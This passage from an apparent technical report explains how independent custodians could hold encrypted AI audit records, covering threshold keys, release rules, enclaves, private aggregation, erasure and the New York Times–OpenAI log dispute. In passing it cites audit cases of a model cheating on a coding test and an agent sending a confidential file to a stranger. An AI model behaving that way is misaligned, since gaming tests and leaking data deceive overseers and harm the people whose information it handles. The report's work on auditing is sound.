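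*Pivot* (2026), a design for a service that runs on a shared key, transfers the existing key to each new committee. If the custodians generated a new key instead, someone would have to encrypt every record key again. Suppose custodians 1, 2 and 3 hold the shares 8, 7 and 10. They multiply these by 3, −3 and 1, the multipliers that restore the key, and get 24, −21 and 10. Each custodian splits its result into shares, one for each member of the new committee, and each member adds up the shares it receives. The sums are shares of the key, 24 − 21 + 10 = 13, although nobody has seen all three numbers. The new committee can have a different size and a different threshold. Each old custodian must also prove that the number it split came from its real share, or a dishonest one could change the key without anyone noticing.

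During a handover, an attacker might control members of both the old and the new committee. With seven custodians and a threshold of four, controlling three on each side would give the attacker six shares, two more than the threshold. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) solves this by raising the threshold to seven until the new committee is in place. It uses a polynomial with two variables, which needs more shares to solve along one variable than along the other. The handover also renews every share.

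According to Hacking Distributed, a handover between committees of 100 members takes 2 megabytes of traffic with CHURP if everyone follows the protocol, compared with 5 gigabytes for the best earlier method. If a member cheats, CHURP switches to a slower procedure. Yurek, Xiang and colleagues argue in *Long Live The Honey Badger* that existing schemes for changing committees do not handle faults gracefully, and propose one that does not depend on messages arriving on time. For seven audit custodians, reliability matters more than traffic, since even an inefficient method would send little data between so few. They would also need sturdier software than CHURP's code, which its developers describe as a research prototype not meant for deployment.

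A new custodian also needs its piece of each encrypted file. If the departing custodian cooperates, it can send over its 250 terabytes of pieces. If it has gone bankrupt and its disks are lost, four of the other custodians must send their pieces, a petabyte in total, to rebuild the missing ones. At 10 gigabits per second, that takes about nine days. Neither method requires decrypting the files, so the records stay secret.

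### Worthless files and second copies

None of these methods checks what a file contains. Encrypted data looks random, so a developer could encrypt and disperse a file full of zeros instead of a complete set of transcripts, and every piece, share and hash would pass inspection. The developer could also encrypt a genuine record with one key and give the custodians shares of a different key. Verifiable secret sharing would confirm that the shares fit together, but not that the resulting key opens the file. The custodians can catch either problem only by opening some of the records, for example a random sample every few months.

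Splitting the key also does not protect the developer's working copy, which can still leak. If a transcript appeared online, investigators might not be able to tell who leaked it, because the developer's copy is identical to the text that any four custodians could decrypt.

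## Releasing records to an auditor

The seven custodians hold the pieces of each encrypted record and the shares of the key, but they also need a procedure for opening a record when an auditor asks. That procedure determines who can block an audit and gives attackers another way to reach the records.

### A request for forty transcripts

Suppose an auditor is investigating a claim that a model cheated on a coding test in March 2028. The auditor signs a request that identifies forty test transcripts by their commitments and states the question under investigation. The request also cites the auditor's authority, such as a contract with the developer or an appointment by a regulator, and gives the date access should end.

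Each custodian checks the request against a release rule that the developer and the custodians fixed before the first deposit. For example, the rule might let an accredited auditor open up to 100 transcripts per investigation but no model weights. Because the rule already exists, the developer can't demand a stricter one once it knows what the auditor is looking for.

The custodians then record the request in a shared log. Each custodian that approves the request uses its key share to calculate a partial decryption for every transcript and sends the results to the auditor. The auditor combines any four partial decryptions to recover a transcript's key, then rebuilds the file and checks it against the commitment.

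After the end date, the custodians stop answering requests under that approval. They can't take back transcripts the auditor has already copied, so the end date limits what the auditor keeps only if the auditor worked on a machine that someone else controls.

The custodians' logs also have to agree with one another. Suppose the auditor may open any 100 transcripts but no more. A dishonest auditor could open 100 with the help of custodians 1 to 4, then another 100 with custodians 4 to 7. Only custodian 4 would have seen both sets of requests, and it might be dishonest too. *Self-Expiring Data Capsule using Trusted Execution Environment* (2019) addresses this risk with a committee whose members keep ledgers of used access tokens, which must end up identical even if some members fail or misbehave.

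### Decrypting without assembling the key

Taher ElGamal published an encryption method in 1985 that custodians can use without ever putting their shares together. Let g be an agreed number, s the committee's private key and h = gˢ its public key, with every calculation modulo a large prime. To encrypt a record's key K, the developer picks a random number r and deposits two values:

A = gʳ and B = K · hʳ

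The factor hʳ hides K. Anyone who knew s could calculate Aˢ, which equals hʳ, and divide B by it. The custodians can produce the same factor without knowing s. Custodian i holds the share f(i) and returns the partial decryption Dᵢ = A^f(i). If any three custodians can open the record, the auditor raises their answers to the multipliers m₁, m₂ and m₃ that would restore the key from the shares:

D₁^m₁ · D₂^m₂ · D₃^m₃ = A^(m₁f(1) + m₂f(2) + m₃f(3)) = Aˢ = hʳ

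The earlier example with five custodians had a key of 13, an agreed number of 8 and a prime of 103, so the public key h is 30, the remainder when 8¹³ is divided by 103. To encrypt the record key 34, the developer might pick r = 7. Dividing by 103 again, A is 72, the remainder of 8⁷, and hʳ is 9, the remainder of 30⁷. B is 100, the remainder of 34 × 9 = 306.

| Custodian | Share | Partial decryption (72 to the power of the share, modulo 103) |
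|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 7 | 66 |
| 3 | 10 | 64 |

The multipliers for these custodians are 3, −3 and 1, so the auditor needs 14³ × 64 ÷ 66³. The remainder of 14³ × 64 is 1 and that of 66³ is 23. The quotient is 9, since 23 × 9 leaves a remainder of 1. The auditor then finds the number that leaves a remainder of 100 when multiplied by 9, which is 34.

The private key, 13, appears nowhere in this calculation. The auditor learns only the factor 9, which opens only one record because the developer picks a new r for each. With numbers of realistic size, the auditor can't recover a share from a partial decryption made with it, although a quantum computer might be able to, as with Feldman's published numbers.

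A custodian might return a wrong number, by accident or to sabotage the audit. Each custodian therefore adds a short proof that it used the share it received when the committee created the key. The proof doesn't reveal the share. If an answer fails the check, the auditor can discard it and ask another custodian. The custodians also encrypt their answers to the auditor, since anyone who intercepted enough answers could recover the record key.

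### Logging the request before anyone decrypts

If the custodians decrypt first and update the log afterwards, they may forget the log or leave it incomplete on purpose. *CALYPSO* (Kokoris-Kogias, Alp and colleagues, 2021) makes the log entry a condition of decryption. The owner encrypts the data to a committee's public key and specifies who may read it. A reader sends a request to a blockchain, whose operators check it against the owner's policy and record it. The committee members decrypt the data only once the request is on the chain.

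The design is also meant to guarantee access once the chain has accepted a valid request, even if the owner has become hostile. An AI developer could not then stop the release by going silent.

Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues show how a simpler design can fail. An outsider copies someone else's encrypted deposit into a new entry that names the outsider as the authorised reader. The custodians then decrypt the data because the request matches the new entry's release rule. To prevent this, the developer has to bind each encrypted key to its original release rule, so that the custodians reject a copy with a different rule.

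The log covers only decryptions that follow the procedure. In the seven-custodian example, any four custodians could combine their partial decryptions in private without creating a log entry.

CALYPSO has been built and audited by outsiders, and its code is published. In a document-sharing test, reading a file took about 10 seconds with 4 committee members and 150 seconds with 256. With seven custodians, the software would add little to the hours or days that people need to review a request.

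CALYPSO would need a significant change for AI audits. It lets the owner revoke access that a reader has not yet used, which protects people who share their own data. But if the developer were the owner, it could cancel an audit before the auditor posted a request. The power to change the access rule should therefore belong to the custodians or a regulator.

CALYPSO's log also hides the reader's identity unless someone calls for an audit of the access, a feature that could help auditors without modification. Custodians could similarly know who had requested which transcripts, while the developer would see only that a request existed.

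The custodians can also keep the log themselves instead of using a separate blockchain. *Self-Expiring Data Capsule using Trusted Execution Environment* notes that if one committee both holds the key shares and keeps the log, a small committee handles requests faster but is easier for attackers to corrupt. AI audits would probably produce few requests, so speed matters less and all seven custodians could keep a key share and a copy of the log.

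### Three rules for releasing records

The custodians can vote on each request, release records automatically after a defined event, or release them unless the developer objects in time. Under each of these rules, at least four custodians have to calculate partial decryptions, so any four can block the audit by refusing, but the rules differ in who else can block it.

| Rule | What opens the records | Who can block access, besides four custodians | Main weakness |
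|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Four custodians approve | Nobody | The custodians have to judge each audit |
| Automatic release | A defined event occurs | Whoever controls the evidence of the event | A false alarm can open the records |
| Release unless the developer objects | The deadline passes, or an arbiter rejects the objection | The arbiter, or the developer if its objection is final | Delay |

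A vote by the custodians suits requests that nobody foresaw. But the custodians may lack the expertise to judge an audit, and a developer that pays them could pressure them.

If a rule releases records automatically, nobody has to judge whether an auditor should see them. A public event, such as the model's release, is a better trigger than a report from the developer, because the developer can't hide it. For example, if the rule opened a model's test transcripts to accredited auditors when the developer reported a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, the developer could block the audit by not reporting the incident.

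A missed message can also trigger the release of records. Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues describe a "life insurance" policy for whistleblowers, in which a custodian publishes their files unless it regularly receives a signed message from them. A developer could send the custodians such a message every month. If the developer went bankrupt and the messages stopped, a named authority would gain access to the records. A technical failure could also stop the messages, so the rule should include a warning and a grace period.

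Under the objection rule, the custodians notify the developer and wait, perhaps for 14 days, before releasing the records. If an objection alone were enough to stop the release, the developer could again withhold its records. An objection should therefore only pause the release while an arbiter decides whether it is based on one of a few agreed grounds, such as that the request exceeds the auditor's authority.

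A 14-day delay would matter in an urgent investigation. OpenAI and its outside investigators agreed on their questions on 29 July, so the wait would have ended on 12 August, four days before the last visit ended. Advance notice does less harm to the evidence, because the developer can't change a transcript without breaking its commitment.

The objection rule is probably the best default for test transcripts and change logs. Auditors need these records often, and under this rule the developer has to act to stop their release. Model weights are more dangerous if they leak, so a vote with a higher threshold suits them better.

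### Reading the records, with or without a copy

Auditors who receive readable copies can use their own software, return to a transcript months later and show it to a second expert. But the copies can leak if an auditor loses a laptop. METR's team needed an AI model to get through its transcripts, and if an auditor uses an outside service for this, the transcripts can leak from there too.

An auditor can read the records in a supervised room, on a machine with no internet connection, and someone checks the notes before the auditor takes them out. This prevents copying in bulk but can't stop an auditor from remembering a trade secret. The machine needs enough computing power to search and analyse thousands of transcripts.

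Whoever runs the room has power over the audit. Lawyers for The New York Times worked on machines that OpenAI controlled, and they lost work when OpenAI's engineers erased one of the machines. A custodian could run the room instead, but that custodian could then read any record displayed there, which the split key was meant to prevent.

A trusted execution environment can prevent the room's operator from reading the records. The processor isolates a program, encrypts its memory and issues an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which program is running. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used such an environment in a five-step procedure to test a model without revealing its weights to the auditor or the test to the developer.

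1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and its data.
2. The environment starts from publicly known software and creates a new pair of keys. The developer and the auditor check the attestation.
3. The developer encrypts the model for this environment, and the auditor does the same with the test.
4. The environment decrypts both, runs the test and outputs one overall result.
5. It publishes an attestation that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the data.

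Users can later ask for an attestation that the model answering them is the one that the auditor tested.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It scored 51.4% on general-knowledge questions, compared with 58.9% for an uncompressed version on an ordinary graphics processor.

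The prototype was slow because the enclaves had no GPU. It processed 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours instead of 8 minutes and cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper gives the overhead as 21.7 times, but that figure matches a run on an ordinary processor without the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with similar protections to cost about five times as much as normal use.

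Everyone involved has to trust the hardware maker, in this case Amazon, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such environments. Running the same audit on hardware from several makers would make the result more credible, but it would also put the model and the test at greater risk, because a flaw in any one environment could leak them.

*Attestable Audits* tests a model, but custodians could adapt the method to stored records. They would send their partial decryptions to the environment, which would run an agreed query and release only the answer. For instance, an auditor could ask how many of the March transcripts mention the test's scoring program.

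The custodians would have to examine each query, since the environment would also run a program that printed every transcript. Queries that are harmless individually can still reveal too much together. For example, if one query shows that 12 of 100 transcripts mention the scorer, and another shows that 11 do when transcript 37 is excluded, then transcript 37 mentions it.

Agreed queries are also better suited to testing a specific claim than to finding something auditors don't yet know to look for. METR's investigators could not have written a query in advance to discover that a name they had taken for a project phase belonged to an agent. They learned this only by reading further.

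### Proving an answer without opening the records

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation on secret data is correct without revealing the data. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system called ZKAudit on this idea. The developer publishes commitments to its training data and to the final weights, with a proof that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor then submits a question as a program. The developer runs it on the same data and weights and publishes the answer with a second proof.

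The researchers tried several questions on small models:

| Question | Data | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does a recommender system rank an item suspiciously low? | About 900,000 film ratings | $0.42 to estimate its position within 5 percentage points; $10.59 within 1 point |
| Does the training set contain images similar to a copyright holder's? | 1,020 photographs of flowers | $108 |
| How would the recommendations change if the training had been different? | The same film ratings | $8,456 |

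The last question costs so much because the developer has to prove two complete training runs. The researchers estimated the cost from the training they had carried out, without generating every proof for those runs. They compare the $8,456 with the $13 million that the average S&P 500 company pays for a financial audit. The comparison is too favorable to ZKAudit, because its figure is for one question about a small film recommender.

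A proof takes about 10 milliseconds to check but much longer to produce. For a small image classifier, proving one training step on a single image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. Alves and colleagues, whose company offers a different method, say that proving one pass through a large language model takes minutes to hours. A frontier training run involves so many passes that proving a whole run this way is far from feasible.

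ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture, which frontier developers often keep secret, and it does not detect manipulated training data. The developer must also produce the proofs itself, so it can block an audit by declining to run the program. If that happened, custodians would still be useful as a second source of the records.

### Two AI designs with threshold keys

The designs of two AI systems, TRUST and EigenAI, include threshold keys, but neither comes with much evidence that this part works. The *TRUST* paper has only one sentence on distributing keys this way. The interface it publishes for the program that would run the system has functions for voting, rewards and penalties, but none for releasing a key. The paper's main results are about how well the auditors judge reasoning.

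In EigenAI's release procedure, the holders of the key shares also check that the attestation from a verifier's trusted execution environment is recent before sending their shares to it, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation. Unlike the ElGamal calculation, this procedure briefly assembles the full key inside the protected hardware, which erases it after rerunning the model.

Alves and colleagues plan to replace the key periodically to limit what a stolen key could open. The holders of the shares would then refuse to rebuild a retired key. Custodians of audit records would instead have to keep old keys usable until the retention period ended.

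The EigenAI paper reports tests of reproducibility and speed, but not of the key service. In 10,000 runs on Nvidia H100 processors, the model always gave the same output for the same input, and the changes that made this possible slowed the model by about 1.8%. Outputs from an older processor, the A100, never exactly matched those from the H100.

| System | What the researchers tested | What they describe without test results | Commercial interest |
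|---|---|---|---|
| *Attestable Audits* | Benchmarks on a small language model in an enclave | Larger models on protected GPUs | None apparent; all at the University of Cambridge |
| ZKAudit | Proofs for small models and several audit questions | Proofs of complete training runs, with estimated costs | None apparent; all at universities |
| TRUST | Accuracy of audits and resistance to dishonest auditors | Threshold distribution of keys | University researchers, but the paper includes a plan to charge fees |
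| EigenAI | Identical outputs and speed | Threshold key service and private reruns | All work for Eigen Labs, which develops the product |

TRUST's plan would give 70% of the fees to auditors and 15% to the project's treasury. These financial interests don't invalidate either design, but outsiders should test the key systems before anyone trusts those systems with audit records.

### Whether a release route is also an attack route

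Security researchers have long opposed key escrow, the practice of giving a third party keys to other people's encrypted data. In 1993, the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let officials with legal authority listen in. Two federal agencies would each hold one part of every chip's key, so Clipper was a form of committee custody with a two-of-two threshold. The next year, the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could forge the data officials needed to identify the key and still use the encryption. The government abandoned the chip within a few years.

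The best-known statement of the objection is *Keys Under Doormats*, which fifteen security specialists published in 2015 after officials again asked for access to encrypted messages. They argued that no one can build a means of access that only authorised people can use. Such access would also complicate systems and create new flaws, and the stored keys would attract attackers. Services could no longer delete keys after use, a practice that protects old messages from later theft.

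In 2004 and 2005, intruders took over the lawful wiretapping function in Vodafone Greece's network and used it to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

The objection to escrow is weaker for a company's own records. A private message may have no readable copy outside the two users' devices, so escrow creates an access route where none existed. An AI developer already keeps readable transcripts and checkpoints on its own systems, where a thief can try to steal them. Police also want quick access to the messages of millions of people, whereas custodians would handle a few requests about one company. The custodians could therefore keep their key shares offline and check each request by hand.

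Shared custody still adds risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer and each of the seven custodians have a 5% chance of a serious break-in during a year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance that four or more custodians suffer one is about 0.02%, compared with 5% for the developer. But the assumption of independence is optimistic. If all seven use the same release software, one flaw could expose every share.

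An attacker might also steal an auditor's signing key and use it to send the custodians a convincing request. Four honest custodians would then release the records to the attacker. To prevent this, the custodians should confirm each request with the auditor through a separate channel. Notifying the developer also helps, because it may recognise that no such audit is under way.

The objection is strongest for records that the developer would otherwise have deleted, such as old user conversations, because keeping them for auditors exposes them to theft. The committee can limit this risk by creating a new key every few months and destroying each old key when the records it encrypts are due for deletion. Those records become unreadable once four of the seven custodians have erased every copy of their shares of that key.

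Model weights need the most caution because whoever steals them can run the model. A developer could deposit only a hash of the weights and let auditors examine them on its own premises, but it could then refuse to produce them. If custodians hold the weights, they should release the decryption key only to a trusted execution environment, so that no auditor takes away a copy.

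## Keeping deployment telemetry that contains personal data

Telemetry from a released model arrives every second, so the developer has to commit, encrypt and deposit it continuously, rather than once as with a test transcript. The telemetry also contains what users typed, which may include medical questions, private letters or another company's source code.

The developer may also have to delete the telemetry. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires, and people can ask the company to erase theirs. The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for data that the law requires a company to keep, such as the logs of high-risk AI systems. A voluntary deposit for auditors would not qualify for that exception. Some business customers also have contracts under which the provider keeps none of their prompts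 or answers, so it has none to deposit.

Keeping a summary of each conversation instead of the text does not remove the privacy risk. Chung and Badhe (2026) argue in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* that summaries and inferred facts can reveal sensitive content, so a company should not treat them as anonymous.

### Adding up reports that nobody can read

Sometimes an auditor needs only a number, such as how many conversations set off a safety alert. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes how to compute such a count without showing anyone the individual reports. Each conversation's report is 1 if there was an alert and 0 if there wasn't. The software that makes the report splits it into two shares and sends one to each of two servers run by separate organisations. Server A's share is a random number, and server B's is whatever makes the two add up to the report, modulo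 17 as in the earlier examples.

| Conversation | Report | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 14 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 2 |
| Sum | 3 | 46, remainder 12 | 25, remainder 8 |

Each server publishes only its sum. The two sums, 12 and 8, add up to 20, which leaves a remainder of 3, the correct number of alerts. Server A's share of 11 reveals nothing about the first conversation. Server B received 7 if there was an alert and 6 if there wasn't, but server A has no access to that number. Real systems use a modulus larger than any possible total so that the result can't wrap around.

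A chatbot's provider has to process a conversation to reply, so this method hides individual reports from custodians and auditors but not from the provider. It could be more useful for customers whose contracts forbid retention, because their own software could split the reports and auditors could then count alerts without the provider keeping any text.

### Rejecting impossible reports

One bad report can make the total wrong. If the software had sent server B a 3 instead of a 12 for the second conversation, that report would have counted as 8, and the servers would have counted 11 alerts in four conversations. Neither server would have detected the error, because 3 and 12 look equally random.

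In Prio, each report therefore includes a proof that its value x is 0 or 1, which is the same as proving that x(x − 1) = 0. The software chooses two random numbers, say 4 and 9. It then finds a line f that equals 4 at t = 0 and x at t = 1, and a line g that equals 9 at t = 0 and x − 1 at t = 1. It multiplies the two lines to get h. For an honest report with x = 1, again modulo 17:

f(t) = 4 − 3t  
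g(t) = 9 − 9t  
h(t) = f(t) · g(t) = 2 + 5t + 10t²

The software sends each server a share of the two random numbers and of h's coefficients. The servers first check that h(1), which should equal x(x − 1), is 0. They then check at a random point that h equals the product of f and g. At t = 5, for example, f is 6 and g is 15. Their product, 90, and h(5), which is 277, both leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 17. The servers run both checks on shares, using extra random numbers supplied with the report, so neither sees x.

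If x were 8, the true product at t = 1 would be 8 × 7 = 56, which leaves a remainder of 5. To pass the first check, the software would have to send a false h that equals 0 at t = 1. But two different quadratics can agree at no more than two points, so with a realistically large modulus, the second check would almost certainly expose the false h.

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh tested Prio on five servers around the world. It was 5.7 times slower than collecting the data with no privacy protection, while a system using conventional zero-knowledge proofs was 267 times slower.

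These proofs can't detect a report that is possible but untrue. If a developer's software reported 0 for every conversation, each report would pass.

### Deployments and the unfinished standard

In 2020, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit behind the web certificate service Let's Encrypt, helped build one of the largest systems of this kind with partners including Apple, Google and the US National Cancer Institute. The system used Prio to measure how well COVID-19 exposure notifications on people's phones were working. *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* (Geoghegan, 2022) reports that the two servers belonged to different organisations and ran on different clouds, Amazon's and Google's.

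The system was difficult to test because a full test needed two phones and software from at least three organisations, and a corrupted intermediate result looked just like a valid one. The system is no longer in use. Google and Apple shut down exposure notifications on 18 September 2023, according to Wehealth's *Exposure Notifications*.

The following month, *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox* (Pitman, 2023) announced a deployment for Mozilla's browser. Divvi Up, an ISRG service, would run one server and Mozilla the other, and Mozilla would combine the two servers' sums. ISRG (2025) said in its annual report that Divvi Up was "already solving problems in production".

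Divvi Up uses the Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP), which sets out how the reporting software and the two servers communicate. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has been working on DAP for several years. Its working group had aimed to submit the protocol for approval in December 2023, and in 2025 ISRG described it as in the final stages.

*Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (DAP; Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) is still a draft, and its twentieth revision is dated 21 October 2026. The working group has reached consensus, but the draft still needs a write-up and another revision, and must wait for a document it refers to. That document is probably *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), which specifies the calculations and proofs and is also a draft. An audit scheme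 could adopt DAP now but would have to allow for changes.

DAP protects individual reports as long as one of the two servers is honest, but the total is reliable only if both are. A dishonest server can change the total by any amount, so a developer under audit should not run either one, although Mozilla runs one for its own statistics. Either server can also block the count by refusing to take part. If seven custodians held Shamir shares instead, they could add them in the same way, and any four could publish the total even if the others refused, but DAP supports exactly two servers.

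Small groups are another risk, since a total for one conversation reveals that conversation. DAP therefore sets a minimum number of reports for each total and allows the servers to release each total only once. Someone can get around the minimum by submitting many false reports and subtracting their known values from the total. A developer could also make alerts look rarer by reporting harmless conversations that never took place. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest authenticating whoever sends the reports. An auditor could also compare the number of reports with the developer's billing records.

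### What an auditor can learn from totals

Totals can show how often something happened, but not usually why.

| Audit question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Did alerts become more common after the March update? | Totals before and after the update |
| Does the model refuse more requests in one language than in another? | Totals for each language |
| Were the alerts justified? | A sample of transcripts with alerts |
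| What did the safety filter miss? | A sample of transcripts without alerts |
| Why did an agent send a confidential file to a stranger? | The full record of that session |

The developer and the auditor also have to decide what to count before the conversations take place. If the auditor later thinks of a better question, nobody can recover the answer from the old totals.

Prio works best with numbers that have fixed limits. Another system, Poplar, is designed for text such as web addresses. Poplar reveals only the entries that many people report, so an auditor could learn which sites agents visit most but would not see one agent's attack on an obscure site.

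Auditors need the full text to answer some questions. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, give the example of an office agent that may read internal price lists but may send a certain customer only the public version of a quotation. To judge whether an email broke that rule, an auditor needs to see the user's instructions, the email's recipient and content, and the source of that content. Showing these to an outside auditor could expose the company's costs and customers even if the agent did nothing wrong.

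Their prototype, SealCall, lets an outside service assess such an action without reading it. The user's software turns the action and its context into a list of numbers and encrypts the list. The service compares the encrypted list with encrypted examples of unsafe actions and returns encrypted scores, which only the user's software can read. On 1,252 proposed actions, SealCall achieved an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of unsafe actions that a system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. SealCall could help investigators decide which sessions to read, but they could not tell from a similarity score why the agent acted as it did.

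### Erasing a record by destroying its key

If a custodian has copies of an encrypted record on several disks and backup tapes, it can make them all unreadable by destroying the key, without having to find and wipe each one. This is called cryptographic erasure, and the US standards institute NIST accepts it as a way to wipe storage devices.

With seven custodians and a threshold of four, at least four custodians must destroy their shares to erase a record, so that no more than three shares remain. In general, with n custodians and a threshold of t, n − t + 1 must do so. With a threshold of six, two of the seven are enough, but then two careless custodians could erase a record by accident.

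Deleting one person's data is harder if a single committee key protects everyone's, because the custodians can't destroy that key without losing all the other records. They could instead delete the encrypted keys to that person's records, but all seven custodians have copies and would have to delete them. If one copy of a record's key survived, any four custodians could use it to open that record.

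A better method for telemetry is to encrypt each user's records with a separate key and split that key directly among the custodians. Four of them can erase one person's records by destroying their shares of that person's key. Seven 32-byte shares for each of a billion users would take up only 224 gigabytes. The custodians would need an account number to find the right shares, so the records could not be fully anonymous.

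The keys also have to be random. The agent recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues calculates every event's key from one master secret, so its operator could recreate a key after destroying it.

The witnesses' hashes remain after the erasure, so auditors can still check the rest of the log. But if a record is as short as a one-word reply, someone could guess the word and confirm the guess by hashing it. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing, and encrypting that number with the record. The developer must also delete its working copy, and auditors must delete any copies they have.

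The law is unsettled on whether destroying the key satisfies the GDPR, which does not define erasure. Under its recitals, data is anonymous if nobody can identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used", and destroying the key arguably achieves that. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people in it. That case concerned comments passed to a consultancy, not destroyed keys.

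The encrypted data still exists, though, and someone may eventually break the encryption. If the custodians use ElGamal, a quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public one even after they had destroyed every share. The custodians also can't prove they destroyed their shares. In its 2018 guidance on blockchains, CNIL, the French data protection authority, said that making encrypted data inaccessible comes closer to the effects of erasure, but it did not say the two are equivalent.

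Until a court or regulator settles the question, custodians should delete the encrypted pieces as well as the key shares. Destroying the key would still protect any forgotten backups.

### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

The copyright case between The New York Times and OpenAI shows how retention and privacy can conflict. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted. The publishers feared losing evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally removed deleted conversations within 30 days, and it objected that the order conflicted with its promises to users. The order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements, since OpenAI kept no logs for them. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the logs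 it had already saved.

The two sides then argued over how many conversations OpenAI had to hand over. The news organisations asked for 120 million logs out of tens of billions, and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search those 20 million for keywords and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. Wang rejected this in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

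OpenAI argued that the other conversations were irrelevant and that producing them would needlessly invade users' privacy. Its objection (OpenAI, 2025) cites legal scholar Paul Ohm's article on the failure of anonymisation. The concern is serious because people can identify themselves in what they write, even if the company removes their names.

The publishers wanted the whole sample, and the court agreed that even conversations without their articles were relevant, because OpenAI's claim of fair use depends partly on whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the originals. Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but found three safeguards sufficient: the sample was a small part of the total, OpenAI would remove identifying information, and a court order restricted how the parties could use the logs. He also distinguished the users from people whose phones had been tapped,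 because the users had voluntarily given OpenAI their conversations. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it complied with the ruling.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Moreno's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* (2026) reports that in July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them. OpenAI denied violating the preservation order, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026).

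Auditors face the same choice between searching conversations and sampling them at random. OpenAI's keyword proposal resembles the search that produced the first 285 transcripts for METR's team, and in both cases the company would have decided what counted as relevant. A random sample takes that decision away from the company but exposes the conversations of people who have nothing to do with the investigation. The case also shows a drawback of keeping conversations for auditors, since a court can order whoever holds them to produce them for another purpose.

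### A retention scheme with three tiers

A developer could limit these risks by keeping totals for all use, transcripts for a small sample, and full records only after an incident. For AI on company devices, Chung and Badhe similarly suggest keeping a minimal record of each event for routine security checks and investigating more closely, within a limited scope, where needed. The periods and sampling rate below are illustrative.

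| Tier | What the custodians keep | For how long | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals | Daily counts of alerts, refusals and blocked tool calls across all use | 10 years | Any auditor |
| Sample | One conversation in 10,000, chosen at random, and some of those with alerts | 6 months | Accredited auditors, in a supervised room |
| Incident records | All records of the affected accounts from the relevant days | Until the investigation and any court case end | Investigators, after a vote by the custodians |

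If a service handles a billion conversations a day, the random sample would contain 100,000 of them. A fault that affected one conversation in 100,000 would appear in the sample about once a day. A fault that affected one in 100 million would occur ten times a day but appear in the sample only about once every three years. Auditors would need the alerts or a user's complaint to find it.

The third tier works only if the records still exist when someone discovers the incident. The custodians could therefore hold all conversations for 30 days, encrypted with a new key for each account each day. After 30 days, they would destroy their shares of that day's keys, except those for accounts involved in an incident. At 10 kilobytes per conversation, this would take 525 terabytes across the seven custodians and cost about $126,000 a year at the storage price used earlier. The greater drawback is the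 loss of privacy, because any four custodians could together read every conversation during those 30 days.

Any one custodian should be able to call for a short hold, perhaps 14 days, so that evidence doesn't expire while the others decide. At least four must then keep their shares for the records to survive. If a user asks for erasure during a hold, the developer would have to show that an exception in the GDPR applies, such as needing the data for a legal claim.

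Customers with zero-retention contracts would appear only in the totals, and an investigator would have to ask those customers for their logs. High-risk systems in the EU would need more than the 30-day store, since the law will require their logs to be kept for at least six months. For other systems, if an incident was discovered after 30 days, investigators would have only the totals and any relevant records in the sample.

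## Checking that the records can still be retrieved and used

Custodians may hold a record for ten years before an auditor asks for it. By then a disk may have failed, or a custodian may have lost its key share or deleted its pieces of the record to save money. Methods for auditing AI often assume that none of this has happened.

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, propose a way to check training that a company has outsourced. The contractor saves the model's state at regular intervals and commits to all the saved states when training ends. A random draw then selects some of the intervals, and a committee reruns them. *OVIG* accepts differences about as large as those between honest runs on different processors, whereas *ReplayAudit* requires an exact match. *OVIG* stores only hashes on the blockchain, so it assumes that the contractor will "keep retained endpoint evidence and any data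 needed for opened replay available off chain".

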